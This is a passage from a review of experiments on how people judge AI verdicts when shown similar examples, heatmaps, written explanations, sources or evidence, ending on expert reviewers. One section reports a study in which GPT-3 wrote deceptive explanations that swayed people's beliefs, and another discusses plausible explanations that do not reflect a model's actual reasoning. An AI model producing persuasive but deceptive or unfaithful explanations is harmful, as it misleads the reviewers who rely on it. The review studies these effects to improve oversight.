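distance(*x*, *x′*) = √ Σ_i (*f_i*(*x*) − *f_i*(*x′*))²

Here *f_i*(*x*) is feature *i* of image *x*. The training images at the smallest distance from *x* are its nearest neighbours. Because the features come from the model, a person may not find the same images similar.

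Influence functions pick examples by their effect on the model instead. One could measure the effect of a training example by retraining the model without it, but doing this for every example would take far too long. Influence functions estimate the effect from the trained model:

influence(*z*, *x*) = −∇*L*(*x*)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

*L* is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. *z* is a training example, and *x* is the case to explain. The gradient ∇*L* lists how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters, and *H* describes how sharply the average training loss curves. ∇*L*(*z*) measures how *z* pulls on the parameters, *H*⁻¹ converts this pull into the distance they would move, and ∇*L*(*x*) converts that movement into a change in the loss on *x*. A negative influence means that giving *z* more weight would reduce the loss on *x*. Removing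 *z* from *n* training examples changes the loss on *x* by about −influence/*n*.

Suppose a model predicts the same exam score for every student, the average of 100 training scores, and its loss is half the squared error. The average is 40, and the student in question scored 50. Here *H* is 1, so a training score of 70 has an influence of −(40 − 50) × (40 − 70) = −300. Removing that score should increase the loss for this student by about 300/100 = 3. Recalculating the average without it gives an increase of 3.08.

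A reviewer doesn't know the correct label, so to explain a verdict one calculates *L*(*x*) as if the verdict were correct. The examples with the most negative influence are then those that contributed most to the verdict, even if it is wrong. Like highlighted words, they are evidence for one side. For large networks, *H* is too big to invert exactly, so the results depend on further approximations. The experiments below all used similarity rather than influence.

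### Three neighbours from the predicted class

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) compared similar examples with heatmaps. They asked 320 Prolific workers whether an image classifier, ResNet-34, had labelled photos correctly. Half judged photos from ImageNet, which has 1,000 mostly familiar categories, and the other half judged photos of dogs from 120 breeds. Everyone saw the classifier's label and confidence score. Some groups also saw either one of three types of heatmap or the three training images most similar to the photo.

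Each person judged 30 photos, plus ten attention checks. The classifier was right about a third of the photos and wrong about another third. The last third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered very slightly to make the classifier mislabel them.

| What participants saw besides the verdict | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
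| Confidence and Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the predicted class. The unrelated heatmap came from a program that marks the most prominent object in a photo, regardless of what the classifier does. This heatmap worked about as well as Grad-CAM.

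On ImageNet, people shown neighbours did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM or the unrelated heatmap. They also did better than the confidence-only group, but the paper doesn't list that difference as significant. On dogs, they did significantly worse than the confidence-only group.

All three neighbours came from the predicted class, which can explain both results. In one adversarial image, the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The neighbours were real lorikeets with a distinctive blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so people could see that the label was wrong. But when the classifier labelled an Eskimo dog as a malamute, the neighbours were malamutes, which look almost the same as Eskimo dogs to most people. The researchers had also removed 71 photos in which the classifier mistook a dog for something else, because people would have rejected those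 labels immediately. So in every remaining error on an unaltered dog photo, the classifier had mistaken one breed for another.

On ImageNet, neighbours also helped people confirm correct predictions that had low confidence scores. People accepted 84% of these when shown neighbours and 76% when shown only the confidence score. For an unclear photo of a cauldron, the classifier found another photo of the same man with a cauldron.

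People shown neighbours may have been right in some of the cases counted as mistakes. The researchers considered the official label debatable for about 63% of the ImageNet photos that the classifier got wrong with medium confidence and that these people misjudged. One photo showed a spider on its web, and the classifier labelled it "spider", but the official label was "spider web".

The experiment probably understates the effect that examples can have, because the confidence-only group saw examples too. Before each question, all participants read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three random training photos of it. The comparison therefore measures what similar examples add to random ones.

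Eleven machine-learning researchers also did the ImageNet task. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM 68.0%. With so few people, this difference could be chance. Knowing how the explanations worked doesn't seem to have helped much, since untrained people scored 76.1% with neighbours and 72.6% with Grad-CAM. No researchers were shown confidence alone, so we can't tell whether either explanation helped them.

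### Why the dog results point both ways

The same paper reports that neighbours were the best form of help on unaltered dog photos. People shown neighbours reached an estimated accuracy of 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for the classifier alone. This estimate is not directly comparable with their poor score in the table above, because the two figures assume very different shares of correct verdicts.

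The researchers sorted the natural photos by difficulty. Easy photos were those the classifier got right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Hard photos were those it got wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. For medium photos, its confidence was around 50%. Each person saw similar numbers of each kind. The researchers then weighted each kind by how often it occurs in the full collection to estimate accuracy in ordinary use.

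| Dog photos | Correct verdicts accepted, confidence only | Correct verdicts accepted, neighbours | Wrong verdicts accepted, confidence only | Wrong verdicts accepted, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87% | 97% | 33% | 44% |
| Medium | 74% | 77% | 67% | 75% |
| Hard | 64% | 60% | 74% | 81% |
| All natural photos | 75% | 80% | 58% | 67% |

People shown neighbours accepted 73.4% of the AI's verdicts on natural dog photos, compared with 66.7% for people shown only its confidence. They also accepted more wrong verdicts at every level of difficulty. Discrimination (*d′*), calculated from the last row, fell from about 0.5 to 0.4, so people were if anything slightly worse at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. The acceptance tendency (*c*) moved from about −0.4 to −0.6, which means they were more willing to accept verdicts overall.

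Accepting verdicts more often raises accuracy in ordinary use, because correct verdicts on easy photos, where the classifier was confident, make up 70.9% of the weighted collection. People accepted about 11 percentage points more of these when they saw neighbours, which adds 7.7 points to overall accuracy. The remaining verdicts together add nothing and may lower it by up to 2.4 points, depending on how many of the verdicts on medium and hard photos were correct.

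| Mix of dog photos | Share of correct verdicts | Accuracy, confidence only | Accuracy, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural and adversarial, as shown | 33% | 61.7% | 57.2% |
| Natural, as shown | 50% | 58.3% | 56.7% |
| Natural, weighted by frequency | about 77% | 75% to 78% (estimate) | 82.9% |

The lead of people with neighbours over the classifier alone is also doubtful. The classifier's 81.1% comes from a rule that accepts every verdict with at least 50% confidence, tested on the full set of dog photos. But the estimate for people leaves out photos with 30% to 40% or 60% to 80% confidence. On the remaining photos, the rule is right about every easy photo and wrong about every hard one. The paper also lists the rule's accuracy at other thresholds, which implies an accuracy of roughly 54% on the medium photos. This gives the rule about 85% overall, which is better than people with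 neighbours.

The ImageNet results are better evidence that neighbours help. People shown neighbours accepted 89% of correct verdicts on natural photos, against 86% for people without them, and 37% of wrong verdicts, against 39%. Their discrimination between the two was therefore higher, at about 1.6 rather than 1.3. After the same correction, the confidence rule scores about 85% on ImageNet, the same as the confidence-only group and about four points below people shown neighbours. Neighbours helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones when the difference between the classes was visible to them.

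### Pointing out which parts match

If two species differ only in a small detail, an interface could point to it. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested this with 355 Prolific workers and photos of 200 bird species. One of their classifiers divides a photo into 49 patches, matches them to patches in similar training photos, and ranks the training photos by their five best matches. Participants saw up to five similar training photos from the predicted species, with boxes around the matching patches, such as the heads of two birds.

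Other groups saw the same classifier's neighbours without boxes, neighbours from a classifier that compares whole images, or no neighbours. In every group, half of the verdicts were wrong. The last column of the table is an estimate of accuracy in ordinary use, where about 85% of verdicts would be correct.

| What participants saw | Correct verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Accuracy, half of verdicts wrong | Accuracy, 15% of verdicts wrong |
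|---|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbours | 90% | 59% | 65.5% | 83% |
| Neighbours by whole image | 96% | 67% | 64.8% | 87% |
| Neighbours by patch, no boxes | 93% | 61% | 65.7% | 85% |
| Neighbours by patch, with boxes | 86% | 47% | 69.7% | 81% |

People shown whole-image neighbours rejected only 33% of wrong verdicts, compared with 41% for people shown no neighbours and 53% for people shown boxes. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suggest that whole-image neighbours look convincing because the classifier picks them for their overall resemblance to the photo. Neighbours chosen by patch are more varied. The boxes also sometimes mark background, which may make people doubt the verdict.

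The fairest comparison is between the two groups that saw the patch classifier's neighbours with and without boxes. The boxes raised accuracy by four points in the experiment, but *d′* is about 1.2 in both groups. The boxes apparently made people more sceptical of all verdicts, which helped because half the verdicts were wrong. If 85% had been correct, the boxes would have lowered accuracy by more than three points. An organisation might still want the boxes if missed errors have serious consequences.

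Comparisons between the other groups are less reliable, because each classifier's users saw different photos and predictions. In the ImageNet part of this study, people shown neighbours did worse than people who weren't (75.8% against 81.6%), the opposite of the 2021 result. According to the paper, the choice of photos may have affected the scores.

### Does the reviewer see the same similarity?

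Comparing examples only works if people can see why the model rates them as similar. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) examined this in 19 studies with 950 Mechanical Turk workers. Two of the models it studied use prototypes, which are small patches of training photos that the model has learned to treat as typical. ProtoPNet compares parts of a new photo with the prototypes for each bird species. ProtoTree checks the photo for one prototype at a time, and each result leads to another check or to a prediction.

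In one task, people saw a verdict with its explanation and judged whether the verdict was correct. They didn't see the name of the species, so they couldn't use what they knew about birds.

| Model or explanation | Correct verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% |
| ProtoTree | 66% | 63% |
| Grad-CAM | 72% | 67% |

People did only slightly better than chance with ProtoPNet and hardly better with ProtoTree. Their ratings of how similar the matched patches looked had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06), and didn't match ProtoPNet's scores either. If a reviewer can't see why a model matched two wings, they can only trust that the match is right.

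In another task, people saw explanations for four different labels of the same photo and had to pick the correct label. When the classifier's prediction was correct, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the prediction was correct, but their accuracy fell to about chance when it was wrong.

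These studies had no group without explanations, so they can't show whether prototypes made people accept more predictions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticises the design for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales and for hiding the strength of each match. Kim and colleagues hid such details because pilot participants found the full explanations too complicated, and a real reviewer might well find them too complicated too.

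Participants valued the explanations anyway. For low-risk uses, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would choose it over one with explanations. For high-risk uses, they wanted 10.9 points.

### Neighbours from several classes

Someone who sees only photos of Caspian terns can judge whether a bird looks like one, but not whether it looks more like another tern. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, therefore showed people one similar training photo from each of the five species the classifier considered most likely. They compared this with showing five similar photos from the top species alone. Sixty people without special knowledge of birds each judged 30 photos.

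| | Five neighbours from the top species | One neighbour from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 77.7% | 50.7% |
| Accuracy in the experiment | 54.6% | 64.6% |
| Discrimination *d′* | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Acceptance tendency *c* | −1.1 | −0.4 |

People who saw several species rejected more than twice as many wrong verdicts. They also rejected more correct ones, so much of the change is extra caution. Unlike the boxes, the additional species seem to have helped people tell correct verdicts from wrong ones, but this is uncertain because each group had only about 30 people.

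The researchers had sampled equal numbers of correct and wrong verdicts, but the AI is right 88.6% of the time on this set of birds, so about 114 of 1,000 ordinary verdicts would be wrong. Judging by the rates in the table, a reviewer would catch 25 of these when shown one species and 56 when shown five. But the reviewer shown five would also reject about 100 more correct verdicts, and accuracy would fall from 83% to 76%. Showing five species is therefore better only if missing an error is more than three times as bad as rejecting a correct verdict. Bansal and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they highlighted the words that supported each label.

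### Examples that include the model's mistakes

Neighbours can also come from the whole training set and be shown with their true labels and the model's predictions, so that people can see how well the model does on similar cases. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) compared showing two such examples with showing feature scores from LIME. Their 26 participants, most of whom had machine-learning experience, either predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 or identified a person's occupation from a short biography.

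Participants first decided 16 cases alone. They then saw the same cases with the model's predictions, eight with feature scores and eight with examples, and thought aloud as they decided. The model was wrong about six of the 16.

| | Alone | With verdict and feature scores | With verdict and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Accuracy, biographies | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

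When people saw similar training examples, they scored higher than they had earlier and higher than the model, which scored 62.5%. They must have done more than copy the examples' labels, because copying would have scored only 63% on income and 60% on biographies.

Examples seem to have helped people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. When the model was right, people gave the correct answer in 114 of 130 decisions with each kind of explanation. When it was wrong, they gave the correct answer in 34 of 78 decisions with examples (44%) and only 16 of 78 with feature scores (21%). Some of this gap arose because the cases shown with examples were easier. People working alone had answered 38 of those correctly, compared with 31 of the cases shown with feature scores. But feature scores reduced the number of correct answers by about half, while examples reduced it only slightly.

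Examples reduced overreliance compared with feature scores, but people still did no better on the model's errors than they had done alone. No group saw the prediction without an explanation, so the study can't show whether examples reduce overreliance compared with showing the prediction alone. Participants also thought aloud, which may have made them more careful than ordinary reviewers.

The recordings give some idea of how people decided to override the model. Chen and colleagues describe three kinds of intuition:

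- **Intuition about the answer.** One participant ignored a prediction because they knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot.
- **Intuition about features.** The model called someone a teacher, but a participant noticed that the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did those of the two professors in the examples.
- **Intuition about the model's limits.** Many participants stopped trusting a verdict when they saw that the model had been wrong about both similar cases.

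Feature scores seem to have interfered with the first of these. One participant said the highlighted words made them "think less", and another described scanning the colours instead of reading the biography. When people couldn't make sense of the scores, they often accepted the model's prediction, even if they had answered correctly on their own. The case was easier to read when it came with examples instead of scores, and people with a strong opinion could ignore the examples.

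In the 130 decisions where the model's verdict was correct, it had never been wrong about both examples, so errors on both were an unusually clear warning that the verdict was wrong. The table shows what people did when the verdict was wrong.

| The model's record on the two examples | Decisions | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about both | 23 | 20 |
| Wrong about one | 22 | 5 |
| Right about both | 33 | 9 |

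More than half of the errors that people avoided came with two examples that the model had also got wrong. These examples worked rather like a confidence score that people could inspect, because they showed that the model was unreliable on similar cases. In an earlier experiment that Chen and colleagues discuss, Wang and Yin found examples less useful than feature scores, which may be because they showed only examples that the model got right.

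Participants didn't clearly prefer the explanation that helped them more. Eleven preferred feature scores and ten preferred examples. Seven of the eleven who preferred feature scores had done better with examples. They found feature scores quicker to take in.

Similar training examples require data with reliable labels, and they can alert people only to errors that resemble earlier ones. In 33 of the 78 wrong verdicts, the model had been right about both similar cases. People took this as a reason to trust the model, and they answered incorrectly 24 times.

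## Written explanations

A written explanation can bring in outside facts and connect them in an argument, which a highlight or a similar training example can't. But a language model can generate an equally fluent argument for a wrong answer, and people who read its explanations tend to agree with it more often whether or not the answer is correct. They reject more errors when they can compare the answer with a source or see that the explanation contradicts it, though they still miss many.

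### Reasons that may not be the model's own

Highlights from LIME or Grad-CAM estimate what influenced a prediction. A language model writes an explanation one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the process that produced the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses "explanation" for any details that support an answer, whether or not they describe how the model reached it.

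A model's written explanation can have little connection to how the model reached its answer. To prepare their experiment, the researchers had ChatGPT write two paragraphs for each question, one explaining why the correct answer was correct and one explaining why the wrong answer was correct. The researchers had picked the answers, so the reasons in these paragraphs can't be what led ChatGPT to those answers. Yet the paragraphs resembled the ones ChatGPT wrote when it was given only the question.

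In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness (whether it reflects the model's actual process), its plausibility (whether it seems coherent to people) and its utility (whether it helps them with their task). A plausible but unfaithful explanation can hide a fault. For example, a language model might recognise posts about atheism by their headers, as the classifier that LIME exposed did, but justify its answers with points about theology.

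Fok and Weld judge explanations by whether they help a reviewer verify a single answer, and unfaithful reasons can still do that. But many readers take the reasons as a report of what the model did. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT, and nine took its responses as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Some got this impression from step-by-step solutions to maths problems, and others from cited sources.

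### A wrong answer, claim by claim

Suppose someone asks whether Edinburgh or Moscow is further north, and a model gives this invented answer:

"Moscow is further north. Its January temperatures average about −6 °C, compared with about 4 °C in Edinburgh, and winters generally get colder with distance from the equator. Moscow lies at 57.8° north and Edinburgh at 55.95°. Geographers usually regard Moscow as the more northerly city."

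Edinburgh is in fact slightly further north.

| Claim | Can a reviewer check it? | What the check reveals |
|---|---|---|
| January temperatures | Yes, in a climate table | True, but doesn't settle the question |
| Winters get colder away from the equator | Yes, with some general knowledge | True in general, but the sea keeps Edinburgh mild |
| Latitudes | Yes, on a map | Moscow lies at 55.76°, so the answer is wrong |
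| What geographers usually think | Hardly, because it names nobody | Nothing |

Only the latitudes expose the error. A reviewer who looks up the temperatures will find them correct and may trust the answer more. If the model had left out its last two sentences, every reason it gave would have been true, but the answer would still have been wrong. If it had given the correct latitudes but still answered "Moscow", the reviewer could have rejected the answer by comparing two numbers on the screen.

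### More agreement with right and wrong answers

Before collecting data for their main experiment, Kim and colleagues preregistered the design and analysis. They gave 308 Prolific workers eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional language model called Theta answered all eight, half of them correctly, and participants never learned which answers were correct. Some answers came with an explanation of up to 180 words, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. Every participant saw each combination once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one.

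In the table, "accepted" means that the participant's final answer matched Theta's. The last two columns are estimates from the group averages.

| What Theta gave besides its answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination *d′* | Acceptance tendency *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.2 | −0.5 |
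| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.1 | −0.8 |

Without any help, people accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers looked more plausible.

When answers had no sources, explanations raised agreement with correct answers by 11 percentage points, multiplying the odds of agreement by about 1.8 (p = 0.002). Agreement with wrong answers rose by 4.6 points, which could be chance if taken alone, but it rose by 8.7 points when answers had sources. Averaged over answers with and without sources, explanations raised agreement by about 9 points for correct answers and 7 for wrong ones. They mostly made people more willing to accept answers, and hardly changed how well people told correct answers from wrong ones.

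Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. When Theta gave no sources, explanations for correct answers scored 5.52 out of 7 and those for wrong answers scored 5.51. When Theta gave only an answer, roughly two thirds or more of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question. With an explanation, only 28% did, whether the answer was correct or wrong.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a second preregistered experiment, which varied how persuasive the model's explanations were meant to be. In it, 320 Prolific workers predicted either whether a person had a high income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw one that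 was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Participants made 20 predictions and learned the correct answer after each.

The researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the model more often and be less accurate. The planned tests found no detectable difference in accuracy between the four conditions (p = 0.44). How often people followed the model did differ (p = 0.03), but not in the expected order. People followed it significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The most persuasive explanations had no clear effect, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language suspicious.

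The researchers also found that the additional agreement came largely from cases in which the model was wrong. This suggests that explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but the analysis was unplanned, and the paper reports no significance test for it. The unchanged accuracy doesn't establish this either. If a model is right 70% of the time, a reviewer who accepts 5 points more of both correct and wrong predictions gains only 2 points in accuracy, which an experiment with 80 people per condition could easily miss.

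These explanations gave people little to verify. A student's study time and absences are already in the table, and a paragraph about them can't show whether the student passed.

### Sources and retrieved passages

Sources worked differently from explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Sources raised agreement with correct answers by about 4 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by about 8, averaged over answers with and without explanations. The planned analysis confirmed that the effect of sources depended on whether the answer was correct (p = 0.002).

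Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. People who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

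Some participants also used the links as a sign of quality without reading them. Twenty-nine wrote that they had rejected an answer because it had no sources. This rule is unreliable because language models sometimes cite sources that don't exist or don't support their claims.

People rejected the most errors when they saw sources without an explanation, but they also accepted fewer correct answers than when they saw both. If the rates in the table held for other models, sources alone would give the highest overall accuracy only for a model that is right less than about 57% of the time. For a more accurate model, sources with an explanation would give higher overall accuracy, but people would miss more errors.

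One can also put the evidence itself on the screen. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 Prolific workers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be as misleading as possible, using facts from Wikipedia. Each of five groups saw different material:

- the claim alone,
- ten paragraphs that a search program had retrieved from Wikipedia,
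- an explanation with a verdict from GPT-3.5, which had received the same paragraphs,
- both the paragraphs and the explanation, or
- two texts from GPT-3.5, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false.

GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict for 78% of the claims. The table shows people's accuracy separately for the claims GPT-3.5 got right and the claims it got wrong, including for groups that didn't see its verdict.

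| What participants saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with the explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), and both groups did much better than people who saw only the claim (59%). People also took only one minute per claim with the explanation, compared with two and a half with the passages. But when the model was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones, so they don't seem to have noticed which ones needed more attention.

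Showing people the explanation along with the passages didn't combine the advantages of both. If every judgement that matched the model's verdict counts as acceptance, people's ability to tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones (*d′*) was between 0.9 and 1.0 with or without the explanation. Their tendency to accept verdicts (*c*) moved from about −0.4 to −0.7, so the explanation mainly made them more likely to accept the model's verdict. These estimates are rough because each group had only 16 people, who each saw four or five claims that the model got wrong.

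For about one claim in five, the passages also lacked some of the necessary evidence because the search program had missed it. The model was right less often on these claims (68% instead of 80%), and people who saw the passages were less accurate too. A reviewer who reads the same incomplete evidence as the model can easily make the same mistake.

### When people do read the evidence

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found that people read evidence far more often if it is part of the task. Their 208 Prolific workers each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, with a verdict and a confidence score from a language model. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Two documents the model had used were one click away on the same screen. For each claim, participants could accept the verdict or choose to do more research.

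One group saw no explanation, a second saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the model's uncertainty. The method used for the third group looks for the passages whose agreement or conflict most affects the model's confidence, then has the model describe them. This is one way to make written explanations more faithful, and the researchers expected it to reduce overreliance.

| Explanation | Correct verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Participants who opened every document |
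|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

Acceptance did not differ significantly between the groups, and *d′* was about 1.0 in all three. Only three participants never opened a document, whereas most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a link. The documents were easier to reach than the links, and they may also have seemed more important because the task was to check facts.

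Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance if people have access to the evidence. That may be true, but every group had access, so the experiment can't show what effect that access had. Each group judged fewer than 300 wrong verdicts in total, which is too few to rule out an increase in overreliance as large as the 7 points Kim and colleagues found.

More worryingly, the last column of the table shows that people who saw an explanation were much less likely to open every document, even though each was only a click away. They may have felt that the explanation already told them what the documents contained. This did no measurable harm here, but it would if an explanation quoted one document and left out another that contradicted it.

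The design also encouraged people to study the AI's output. In early tests, participants read the documents and largely ignored the AI. The researchers then added a five-minute time limit and asked participants whether to use the AI's verdict, rather than whether the claim was true. These changes made sense for research on explanations, but an organisation that mainly wants correct answers might prefer that people read the documents and largely ignore the AI. Researchers have also tried giving evidence without a verdict to people who rate language models.

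### Arguments for both answers

Showing people two opposing arguments should make them less likely to accept a wrong answer without thinking. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, replacing the model's single explanation with opposing arguments raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where that explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims where it was right. Both differences are statistically significant. By the same calculation as before, *d′* is about 0.75 in both conditions, while *c* moves from about −0.8 to −0.2. People became less inclined to accept the model's verdict, but no better at recognising when it was right.

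This may be because readers had to judge the arguments largely by how convincing they sounded. One false claim was that Joe Torre, a baseball manager, ranked third in history for wins. The model's argument for the claim repeated that he ranked third, and its argument against put him fifth, which was correct. Readers had no way to tell from the two texts which rank was right. About 42% of the explanations people gave for their decisions compared the strength of the two sides.

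In another 27%, people noticed that both texts supported the same answer. GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side, or undermined its argument by mentioning the true facts. This gave readers a clue that they wouldn't have with a model that argues better for false claims. Debates between two models add replies and rebuttals, which may expose false claims that a single pair of arguments doesn't.

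### Contradictions and bad logic

A reader can spot a contradiction without knowing anything about the subject. Kim and colleagues used 12 explanations for wrong answers, and three of them contained a contradiction. One of these explanations, from Theta, included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half.

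People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one (p = 0.002). The researchers planned this comparison in advance, but they didn't plan the contradictions, which came from ChatGPT. As a result, only three questions had contradictory explanations, and their wrong answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. None of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment didn't test how often people reject a correct answer because of one.

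People still accepted about 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained contradictions, close to the 73% accepted when there was no explanation. The contradictions roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of having an explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find contradictions and highlight them for readers, but the other nine wrong explanations contained none.

Si and colleagues examined how people rejected wrong explanations. When people saw only the explanation, 41% of correct rejections came from noticing that it contradicted itself. In one case, the model labeled as false a claim about where Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave details that confirmed the claim. When people also had the passages, 64% of correct rejections came from the passages and only 16% from noticing contradictions.

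These explanations come from GPT-3.5 in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will have fewer contradictions to help them spot the remaining errors.

An explanation can also be free of contradictions and still fail to support its conclusion. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this with misleading explanations in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024). In their study, 1,192 Prolific workers rated how true 20 news headlines or trivia statements were, saw feedback from an AI, and could then change their ratings. Half of the feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and others also saw reasons that GPT-3 had written by completing sentences such as "This is FALSE because..." for both true and false statements.

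Deceptive feedback changed people's beliefs more when it came with reasons than when it didn't. Deceptive reasons were also more persuasive than honest ones. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not necessarily harder to deceive. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), adds that people found illogical explanations less credible, which weakened the deception. This fits the results on contradictions, because a reader can notice a gap in an argument without looking anything up.

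The comparison between deceptive and honest explanations is less reliable, because the researchers mislabelled at least one of their printed examples. They count the statement that a plane's black box is black as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. If the experiment contained other mistakes like this, some people who seemed to be deceived were correctly changing their minds.

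### What persuades and what can be checked

Specific details make a false explanation more convincing if readers can't check them. In the study by Danry and colleagues, one false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The AI supported it by describing a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. Participants couldn't look this up during the task, so the name of the city added credibility without helping them test the claim. Similarly, some participants in the experiment by Warren and colleagues trusted documents more if they contained statistics, although the researchers had removed the names of the sources.

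Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations also raise people's confidence without helping them find errors. None of these experiments varied fluency while keeping the content the same, so its effect is harder to isolate. But the nearly identical ratings for Theta's correct and wrong explanations suggest that people can't use fluency to find errors. Explanations also don't need persuasive language to increase agreement. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, only the neutral explanations clearly increased it.

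Long or fluent explanations can still be useful. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a language model's reasons helped people with law school questions. Those questions contain all the information needed to answer them, so a reader can check each step of the argument against the text. With Theta's questions, a reader usually had to look outside the explanation, and most people didn't.

Of these features, sources have the strongest evidence, because Kim and colleagues assigned them at random and found that they increased agreement with correct answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. The evidence for contradictions is weaker, and a developer can't supply them on purpose. But a developer can have a model state the facts that its answer depends on, such as the two latitudes, and link each one to a passage that the reviewer can open on the same screen. No experiment here tested exactly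 that design. The closest test was in the study by Si and colleagues, where one group saw both the passages and an explanation that cited them. When the model was wrong, that group still judged only 43% of the claims correctly.

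## Expert reviewers

Experts accept fewer incorrect AI predictions than beginners do, but they still accept many. Most of the controlled experiments come from medicine, where radiologists have accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses they were shown for chest X-rays. Experts do better mainly because they are better at judging the case themselves. There is weaker evidence that they are also more willing to overrule an AI.

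### Three kinds of expertise

An expert reviewer may know the subject, how machine learning works, or the errors of the particular model. A radiologist can reach a diagnosis without the AI. A machine-learning researcher knows that a heatmap highlights something even when the prediction is wrong. Someone who has used one model for years may have noticed that it misses tumours in a certain place, and so know which of its predictions to doubt.

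Nearly all the medical experiments test knowledge of the subject. There is little evidence on machine-learning knowledge, though the 11 researchers Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen tested on photos did about as well as untrained people. Knowledge of a model's errors is hard to test with a simulated AI, because researchers often choose at random which cases it gets wrong, which leaves no pattern to learn.

People can have experience with AI in general without knowing where a particular model tends to fail. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study on mammograms, records radiologists' experience with AI tools separately from the number of mammograms they have read. A senior radiologist had told the researchers that many colleagues had bad experiences with older systems. Such experiences could make a radiologist distrust all of a new system's predictions, including the correct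 ones.

### Mammograms with the wrong category

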